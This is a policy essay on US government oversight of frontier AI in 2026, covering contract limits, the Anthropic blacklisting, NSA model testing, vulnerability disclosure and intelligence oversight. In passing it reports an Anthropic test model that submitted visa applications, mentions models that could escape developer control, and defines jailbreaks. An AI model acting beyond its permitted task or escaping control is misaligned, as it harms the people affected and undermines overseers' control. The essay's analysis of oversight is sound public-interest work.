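AI companies set usage policies that limit what customers may do with their models. A company can write these limits into the contract, then sue or end the deal if the customer breaks them. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests and, if it runs the model on its own servers, cut off a customer that misuses it. On a classified government network, it can usually rely only on the contract and the model's refusals.

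Anthropic accepted most military and intelligence work but refused to support mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted its suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly argued that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he pointed out that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and that AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

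Both uses were in dispute because American rules don't clearly prohibit them. The Pentagon's weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomy. The meaning of "autonomous weapon" is also contested. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that the official definitions need updating. A promise to stay within the law therefore leaves the Pentagon considerable freedom over both uses.

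OpenAI, by contrast, accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording in its Pentagon agreement, but said in March 2026 that it had added a bar on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially bought personal data. It also said the agreement did not at that time cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA. As OpenAI describes them, these terms are close to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. How much protection they give depends on how "intentional" is interpreted and on the rest of the contract, which the public has not seen. The other developers that supply classified systems have published even less about their terms.

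### Two courts on one blacklisting

The Pentagon moved its business to other companies. On 3 March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, which allowed him to keep its products out of other defence contractors' work. Anthropic sued in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where a federal judge ruled in August that Hegseth had misused the statute and had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, which the judge called "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge permanently blocked that supply chain risk designation.

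Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two cases involved statutes with different wording. The California case turned on the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which applied in Washington, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate one. The majority therefore concluded that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. The dissenting judge thought that this Act, too, required malice.

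The Pentagon's evidence was modest. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges asked only whether that fear was reasonable, and gave the government the benefit of the doubt because national security was at stake.

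Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) is more sceptical. The firm points out that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates. By that standard, almost any AI developer is a potential risk, since every developer trains its models and most update their products.

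The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct: the California judge saw a company that had suffered for its public statements, while the Washington majority saw one that had refused a contract term. The majority's view has wider consequences. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the statute against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. A developer that insists on a limit would risk losing every customer that does defence work, as well as its own contract.

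By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, and the designation was still in force. The designation covers defence department contracts, so it does not by itself apply to the CIA. The NSA is part of the department, and its reported use of Mythos during the dispute suggests that the ban has exceptions or that officials have not applied it in every case.

### NSPM-11 and the off switch

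NSPM-11, which Trump signed between the designation and the two rulings, applies the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system they depend on, disable or degrade it, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy.

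The first requirement makes sense because, if a supplier can switch a system off from California, an angry executive or a foreign hacker who has broken into the supplier could shut it down during a war. Unapproved updates are also a risk. A new version of a model may handle the same request differently, so an analyst who has learned where the old version makes mistakes has to learn this again for the new one. The simplest way to comply is to run a fixed copy on government machines.

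The effect on usage policies is less clear. A contract term doesn't physically prevent a use, so an agency could argue that a written ban on mass surveillance is compatible with the memorandum. Training a model to refuse such requests is harder to defend, because the refusal does prevent a use. The termination clause may discourage both written bans and trained refusals, since a company can't know what officials will treat as a "pattern of conduct". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements, and how much a supplier can still refuse will probably depend on their wording.

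### Should a supplier have a say?

The first argument for leaving these decisions to the government is that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off an agency's money, but nobody elected Amodei. Companies also see only fragments of a classified operation and may misjudge it, and a missile maker doesn't get to approve each target. Finally, people who like Anthropic's limits might not like the next company's. The reasoning that protects Anthropic would also let an owner with business in China forbid the use of his model to defend Taiwan.

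However, "lawful" is a weak limit when the executive writes so many of the rules. The president can change Executive Order 12333, his attorney general approves the procedures under it, and government lawyers interpret both in secret. A company that declines to take part doesn't stop the government from acting either, because it withholds only one product and the Pentagon has other suppliers. But if the government can't find any developer willing to build a particular surveillance tool, the public learns something that might otherwise have stayed in a classified briefing.

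The government has the stronger argument on military operations abroad, because a commander needs to know that his tools will work and the supplier is badly placed to judge his decisions. Domestic surveillance is a harder case. Elections are a much weaker check on monitoring that voters don't know about, and the people being monitored are the same voters who are supposed to hold the government to account. A supplier's refusal has some value here, but it is a weak safeguard because the company can rarely see what happens on a classified network, it has a financial reason to give way, and the agency owes it no explanation. A statute limiting such surveillance would be a better safeguard, and would make it much safer for suppliers to agree to "all lawful purposes".

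### Buying Americans' movements

Suppose a defence intelligence agency suspects that foreign spies are watching an American shipyard. It buys a year of the surrounding city's phone-location records from a data broker and uses a model to profile everyone whose phone came near the gates.

The law probably permits the purchase. Mother Jones calls such buying entirely legal, and the agencies agree, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought phone-location data and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant. Section 702 doesn't apply, because the broker sells willingly and the agency isn't targeting foreigners abroad. Under Executive Order 12333 the agency needs an authorised purpose, and catching spies is one. The DNI's office issued common rules for sensitive purchased data in 2024, but a later director can drop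 these internal policies. NSPM-11 does not restrict the purchase, and an AI company's terms don't yet matter because nobody has used a model.

The records usually carry a code for each phone instead of a name, but the codes don't hide much. A phone that spends its nights at one house and its days at the shipyard almost certainly belongs to a worker who lives in that house, and property records may supply the name. A model could make these matches for the whole city in an afternoon, whereas an analyst working by hand could make them for a few suspects. No warrant rule clearly applies to this step either, since the agency already holds the data. Its procedures under the executive order may limit, perhaps strictly, who can search the records and how long the agency can keep them. The Defense Intelligence Agency kept its American location data apart and told Wyden that staff had received permission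 to search it only five times in two and a half years. That safeguard would be nearly worthless if a single permission let a model search the entire file.

Next the model adds what each person's movements suggest, such as Friday visits to a mosque or trips to a union hall, a clinic or a protest. At this step, the choice of presidential directive matters. Under Biden's framework, the agency could not have profiled people solely because they had worshipped or protested. Marking someone as a possible security threat would have counted as high-impact, so the agency would have had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and list the project in its yearly inventory. Under NSPM-11, the agency has to ask whether the surveillance is unauthorised or unlawful. If its lawyers have approved the purchase and the purpose, they will probably answer no.

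The contract might stop the work at this point. Profiling a whole city looks like the mass domestic surveillance that Anthropic refuses to support, and OpenAI's published terms specifically mention bought data. Profiling three suspects would be much harder to call "mass", and neither company has said publicly where between three people and three hundred thousand the term begins to apply. A supplier that has accepted "all lawful purposes" without further limits would have no grounds to object. The agency could also download an open-weight model and run it unmonitored by any supplier, and NSPM-11 encourages the use of open-source AI.

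More than two dozen civil-liberties groups had this kind of project in mind when they urged Congress in November not to renew section 702 through a must-pass bill. In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that AI makes it "cheaper and easier than ever" to analyse Americans' data at scale. They want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and an end to warrantless purchases from data brokers. If Congress agreed to both, the agency would need one warrant to buy the file and another to look up a shipyard worker's messages in the section 702 database.

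The profiles could currently lead to a report that names a welder as a possible foreign agent. The agency's procedures would determine whether it could give his name to the FBI, which would still need a warrant to search his house. But NSPM-11 does not require the agency to tell the FBI if a model wrote the report and nobody read the records behind it.

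## Should intelligence agencies help decide which models are dangerous?

The NSA uses new AI models, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 now also lets its director decide which ones are covered frontier models. The agency has an interest in those decisions because its hackers may want the same models and the software flaws the models find.

### What the June order set up

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to build a testing system. They had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can hack, and decide how well a model must do on it to count as covered. Before deciding whether a model is covered, the NSA director must consult CISA's director, the president's science adviser and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, but the order gives none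 of them a veto.

The three bodies also had to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is building would count as covered. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose together which partners get early access. These might be banks or utilities that need time to fix their systems. The 30 days come before that limited release, so the public may wait longer.

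An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump dropped it after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), a critical analysis from a legal policy institute. The analysis cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI czar in March, helped persuade the president to wait. Sacks withdrew his opposition once the window shrank to 30 days.

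The order bars officials from treating its section on testing as authority to create a compulsory licence or approval. It does not affect any power that a department already holds under another law, so it is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that press accounts describe.

The order also doesn't settle what happens if officials and the company still disagree after the 30 days. The Brennan Center thinks the company could apparently release the model anyway, but would know that it risked legal and financial retaliation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly calls the order "voluntary in form" and stresses how much machinery it sets up.

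### What has operated since

The most visible result is a clearinghouse that the administration set up in July, where AI developers and the operators of essential services share the software flaws they find so that they don't all search the same software. Cairncross said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

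Much less is known about the testing of unreleased models. On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Staff from large technology companies went through it at the White House the next day. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke in late August of many conversations with developers, but Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that any company had begun providing models through the programme.

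The framework leaves out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The article gives no official reason but notes that open models do not yet match the best American ones. That doesn't explain much, because a model that is worse at hacking would fall below the threshold even without an exemption. Competition with China is a more likely reason. Chinese developers would be very unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models, so a review of open models would in practice delay only American ones.

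The exemption is still hard to defend on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards after release, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A check before release therefore matters more for an open model. The NSA can test an open model once it is public, but by then attackers have it too.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the publicly available version of the same model. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the instruction under a power outside the order. The Brennan Center reports that the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole that might let foreign adversaries get around the models'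 restrictions on finding software flaws.

The June order gives Commerce only a consultative role in testing, and the department must work through its measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first draft did not include that limit, according to Defense One (2026). But the bureau relied on export-control law and didn't need the order. The government's first forceful decision about a dangerous model came from a department with no vote in the new system, before the classified tests could have been ready.

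The administration later lifted the restrictions. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had closed a serious loophole or the bureau had overreacted. Some suspected that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic played a part, but the administration's allies denied it.

The episode gives other developers reasons both to volunteer for testing and to avoid it. A company that lets the NSA examine a model early might avoid a sudden order later, but the examination might also reveal a weakness that prompts one.

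### The civilian testers

The government already had a civilian testing centre, set up at the Commerce Department under Biden. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In April its new director lost the job days after his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now also acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

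Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become an informal extra boss for the centre, whose staff had been asked to report to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published reports nobody outside would notice if findings were softened.

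The administration has weakened CISA as well, cutting its staff by a third and forcing out nearly all its senior career officials by June. The Treasury knows the banking system but has little expertise in AI. Three bodies formally share the testing, but only the NSA has both the skills and the staff to do it, even after what the Brennan Center calls a politically motivated purge of its leadership in 2025.

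The NSA's threshold also covers only hacking, so a model could help somebody make a pathogen, or escape its developer's control, without becoming a covered frontier model. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test the real-world safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. Developing better tests is ordinary civilian measurement work, and CAISI is the obvious body to do it.

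### An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump has called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the group and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil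 Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It set up three committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross lead a separate working group on carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks, who had resisted the longer testing window, will lead a study of AI's risks by the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

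The leaders had already warned companies that week not to delay reporting incidents, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which will coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. The department's task force includes the FBI, according to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bracewell, 2026).

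The case for putting Clayton in charge is that he can see secret reporting on foreign theft and attacks, and he knows how to regulate companies because he once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. But his two jobs could put pressure on the estimates of Chinese progress. The law governing his post requires intelligence to be independent of political considerations, yet an analyst who concludes that China is further behind than the White House believes would undercut the mandate of a group that the analyst's own boss leads.

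It is also less clear who can hold Clayton to account. As director of national intelligence, he answers mainly to the two intelligence committees, which meet mostly in secret. AI policy also affects consumers, workers and privacy, but the committees that handle those subjects don't normally question the director. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael frames model safety as a national security matter needing secrecy and executive discretion. The Force has been fairly open so far, with White House summaries and television interviews, but Clayton controls that publicity, and it gives nobody the right to question him, which accountability requires in Bovens's terms.

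Michael's job raises a similar problem. He will design the system companies will use to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). He is also a senior official of a department that buys AI models, has blacklisted one of their makers and includes the NSA, so companies may hesitate to tell him about their models' weaknesses.

### The cryptography statement

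On 2 December the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office announced that several American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some of the cryptography now used to scramble data so that only the intended recipient can read it. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). That wording does not rule out an immediate threat to a few systems.

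The agencies did not name the affected systems or set deadlines for replacing them, according to The Paypers. But the NSA separately urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, future machines that could break many of today's codes. The move was already under way, and Trump had ordered it sped up in June. Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that backed the government's call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

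Companies brought the NSA discoveries that could help it read foreign messages, and it publicly urged people to upgrade. This is evidence in favour of its role. Naming the weak systems before their owners had fixed them would have helped attackers. But because of the secrecy, the public still can't check the reassurance or find out whether the NSA learned of other weaknesses and kept them to itself.

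### Who gets the flaws?

An American agency that finds a software flaw unknown to the public should submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for spying and hacking. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the NSA runs the secretariat that receives the flaw and alerts about ten departments and agencies, from the CIA to the Commerce Department. Those with a stake in the flaw (an "equity") have five working days to respond. If they disagree, a review board weighs how widely people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much intelligence it could yield. The board votes if it can't agree, and each year it reconsiders every flaw it has kept.

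A mistaken decision to keep a software flaw secret can do great harm. The NSA used one in Microsoft Windows for years, until April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used the flaw to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

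The process had gaps before AI models could find flaws. It exempts some sensitive operations and some flaws covered by agreements with outside partners, and the public learns very little about its decisions. The government's first public count showed that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it kept secret.

Models could find many more than that. In November OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet. These figures come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. TechCrunch described the 948 more cautiously as "potential issues" and put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners,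 who patched them.

If the NSA found a thousand flaws in a month, a board of busy officials could not weigh each one properly. It would have to judge them in batches or let software sort them, and the agency's hackers could still use any flaw waiting for review. Disclosing every flaw at once would also cause trouble, because small teams of volunteers maintain a lot of important software and can fix only so many flaws a week.

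Models also weaken the usual reason for keeping a flaw secret, that nobody else is likely to find it. If one company's model can find a flaw for $1,300, a foreign agency with a similar model probably can too. The board should therefore disclose a larger share of the flaws models find than it did when finding one took a skilled person months. It could still keep secret a flaw in software that only a hostile military uses.

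The conflict is greatest in the 30 days before release, when the NSA might have a model that neither foreign agencies nor most defenders have. The NSA would gain from using the model to look for flaws in foreign software as well as running it on the benchmark. By August it was testing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in rivals' networks. The June order allows for conditions on how the government uses a company's model, so the framework could bar the NSA's testers from telling its hackers about flaws they find. The framework is secret, so outsiders don't know whether it includes such a ban.

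The conflict could also tempt the NSA to set a low threshold for covered models so that it could see more of them early, though no public evidence shows that it has done so.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA's defenders can reply that no other part of government knows as much about breaking into networks. The agency's hackers know which defences stop a real intruder, and its intelligence reporting shows which techniques foreign agencies already have. A model that rediscovers a method China has used for years adds less danger than one that finds a new method, and a civilian tester without access to secret reporting might not be able to tell which methods are new.

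The history of encryption partly supports this argument. In the 1970s the NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for civilian use. The finished cipher resisted a method of attack that the agency knew about but academics did not publish until around 1990. But the NSA also persuaded IBM, which designed the cipher, to accept a shorter key. That made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key, which the NSA was well placed to do.

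The administration is also partly responsible for the lack of capable civilian testers. OpenAI's Linux search alone cost about an eighth of CAISI's annual budget. The government could pay for civilian testers if it wanted them, although rebuilding what CISA has lost would take years.

### Who should do the testing?

In Britain, a civilian body takes the lead. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The institute then published the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while an older model failed every time. The institute also admitted that, because of a setup error, the models started further inside the network than it intended, according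 to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If an American test contained the same mistake, people without a security clearance would probably never hear of it.

Under a similar arrangement in the United States, CAISSI would run the tests and decide which models were covered, while the NSA would help design the tests and add a secret annex. This would take the decision away from the NSA, which has a conflict of interest, but it would still not be independent of the president, especially if CAISSI's staff answer to the White House. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent testing authority.

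An easier step would be to separate the NSA's testers from its hackers and forbid the testers to share what they find with the hackers. But both groups answer to the same director, General Rudd, and after the 30 days the NSA could repeat the search as an ordinary customer, so the rule would then protect little. Someone outside the agency would also need to check that people were following the rule. An auditor with a security clearance could compare each test's log of flaws with the dates on which the makers of the affected products heard about them.

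The government could publish yearly totals without helping an attacker: how many models the NSA tested, how many it found to be covered, how long the tests took, and how many flaws it reported or kept secret. A Senate bill has provisions on both testing and flaws. The most useful rule would send any flaw found during a pre-release test to the software's maker unless the review board, with the NSA abstaining, votes to keep it secret.

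## Who can check the agencies, and do the checks work?

America's system for overseeing its spies dates from the 1970s. In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied inside the United States on opponents of the Vietnam War, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho to investigate. The Church Committee worked from January 1975 to April 1976. It found that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders and opened Americans' letters, and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation.

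It also examined Project Shamrock, which is probably the closest precedent for the NSA's dealings with AI companies. For thirty years, telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams without a warrant. In the project's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies relied on officials' assurances, and no outside body looked into the arrangement until 1975.

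Congress then created a permanent intelligence committee in each chamber, in 1976 and 1977, and a surveillance court in 1978. A 1980 law required the agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". The Church Committee's records became eligible for release in October 2026, but officials must review them for secrets before releasing them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) encourages the CIA to use AI to speed up that review.

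### The intelligence committees

The two committees have more power over the agencies than any other outside body. Agencies must tell them about failures and significant planned activities, although the president can restrict notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders. The committees can question directors, subpoena documents and write the yearly bill that authorises intelligence spending. A classified annex to the bill sets the amounts. For fiscal 2027, the president requested $81.9 billion for the main intelligence budget.

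The committees have trouble following that money. In its bill for 2027, the House committee complains that a "significant" part of the budget doesn't appear in the documents the agencies send to Congress, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The agencies have had to produce audited accounts every year since 2014, and only one has ever received a clean audit. If the committees can't trace large sums, they will struggle to notice a small project to adapt a model.

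In May 2026 Anthropic's executives demonstrated Mythos to the House Homeland Security Committee, which doesn't oversee the NSA (Government Executive, *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*). General Rudd, the NSA's director, briefed Senator Warner and Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, on the model. The House committee saw what the model could do but not what the NSA did with it, while the senators had to rely on the director's account. Warner's disputed description of the classified tests suggests that members can easily misunderstand such briefings.

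How hard a committee presses also depends on which party runs it. Democrats will control both committees from January, and they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including its contracts, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so that oversight could cover its deals with AI companies.

### Inspectors general

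An inspector general works inside the agency and can see far more than a committee. Inspectors can read the agency's files, interview its staff and subpoena documents from its contractors. They report to the head of the agency and to Congress, and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department, but they can't order the agency to stop anything. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence can each halt an inquiry by their own inspector to protect vital security interests, but must explain why to the committees.

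Inspectors general have become less independent. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again. In practice, then, the law delays a dismissal by only a month, so inspectors may hesitate to criticise a project the president favours.

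Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the whole intelligence community, wants the law enforcement powers that his counterparts in cabinet departments have, such as the power to search and arrest. He told Congress in June that an inspector with such powers could have been the "missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse". These powers would help him preserve evidence that somebody wanted to destroy, but they wouldn't protect him from dismissal. A few good engineers would probably be more useful to him in an inquiry into a model's behaviour.

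### Whistleblowers

An intelligence employee or contractor who wants to alert Congress to an "urgent concern" goes first to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If it does, the agency's director has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it doesn't, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely from the director, who may be the subject of the complaint.

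A whistleblower's complaint can take months to reach Congress. A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, went to an inspector general in May 2025 but reached congressional leaders only in February 2026. The whistleblower's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of withholding the security instructions needed to approach Congress, which the office denied. Section 306 of the Senate's bill for 2027 would let whistleblowers go to the committees without those instructions after waiting seven days for them.

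Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long pushed for this change, proposed an amendment that went much further. It would have restored whistleblower protections that the committee had approved in earlier bills, in some cases five years in a row. It lost 8 to 9, with every Republican voting against it. Intelligence employees can't use the ordinary federal whistleblower system, so those who suffer retaliation mostly have to seek help inside the executive branch.

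The House committee did add one protection for analysts. An amendment by Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would shield them from retribution for working on reports about foreign influence in American elections, according to CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence*. It would not protect an analyst who annoyed the White House by concluding that China was further behind in AI.

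### Judges

The chief justice picks the eleven federal judges on the surveillance court. The court can refuse or restrict surveillance and order an agency to delete what it collected unlawfully. It mostly hears from the government alone, though since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside advisers. It has no authority over hacking abroad under Executive Order 12333.

The court depends on the agency to describe its own systems correctly. In 2009 it learned that the NSA had spent more than two years comparing Americans' phone records with a watch list on which most of the numbers didn't meet the court's standard. The NSA said that no single person had fully understood how the system worked technically. The court made the agency get approval for individual searches until it had fixed the problem. The database had fairly simple rules, and an AI model that chooses its own searches would be much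 harder to describe to a judge.

Ordinary courts can award damages or forbid a programme, but only if the person suing can show that the programme harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to section 702 surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who had sued could not prove that the NSA was collecting their messages. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked an order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue over the collection of call records, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme illegal.

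Even a plaintiff with proof may lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it in court would harm national security. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the surveillance act had not replaced the privilege. People whom a model has wrongly marked as suspicious are even worse off than the 2013 plaintiffs, because they may not know that a model was involved.

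### Auditors and the privacy board

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal spending and programmes for Congress. It can publish findings and recommendations but can't enforce them. The Justice Department has argued since the 1980s that only the intelligence committees may review intelligence activities, so the GAO mostly examines administrative matters. In December 2025, for example, it criticised the quality of the data behind security clearances. The Senate committee says the DNI's office still hasn't carried out all of the GAO's recommendations on clearances. The GAO's head finished his fifteen-year term in December 2025, leaving an acting chief in charge.

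The five-member Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes. It can see classified files, interview officials and publish what it finds, but it can only advise. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, including Edward Felten, a computer scientist. That left one member, two short of a quorum. A judge ruled in May 2025 that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his ruling on hold that July. Even with all five members, the board could review little of the spying on China's AI companies, because its remit is terrorism.

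### The press

Reporters can't compel anyone to talk, and they usually can't verify a classified document with the agency it came from. But the public learned most of what it knows about the NSA and Mythos from reporters, and members of Congress who aren't on the intelligence committees learned much of it from them too.

Reporters' sources now run greater risks. In April 2025 the Justice Department dropped a rule that had largely stopped it from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Washington Post reporter while investigating a government contractor. These risks may deter a cautious engineer with doubts about a model more than they deter a source with a grievance.

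### What the Senate bill would require

The main attempt to adapt this system to AI is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, which has eleven sections on AI. When the committee approved it in May, Warner said it would increase both support for and oversight of the agencies' use of AI, as quoted in JNS's *Senate panel advances Intelligence Authorization Act*.

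Section 705 would do the most for oversight. It would require the director of national intelligence to send the committees a secret report on any novel use of AI that an agency is considering for the coming year. The report would have to describe the risks, the tests already done and the tests still needed. The first would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and then one every 180 days until October 2032.

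A use would count as novel if it was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses, broke a restriction in that inventory, or was "high-impact" under the executive's own policies. The third test is weaker than it looks, because Trump's June memorandum dropped that category for national security systems. The schedule would also let an agency think of a new use in February, deploy it in April and wait until July to tell the committees. The committees could object to a use before it began, but they would have no power to approve or veto it.

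Section 703 would give the director a year to review whether the agencies can control what AI agents have access to and trace each action to a person with a security clearance. Until the review was finished, departments outside the intelligence community couldn't feed its information to their AI agents. The director would then issue guidance and would have to "consider" requiring agencies to log what AI agents do and to be able to reverse unauthorised actions, but could decide against either requirement. The section's definition of an agent excludes models that only give advice, so it wouldn't cover one that read ten thousand intercepts and summarised them for an analyst.

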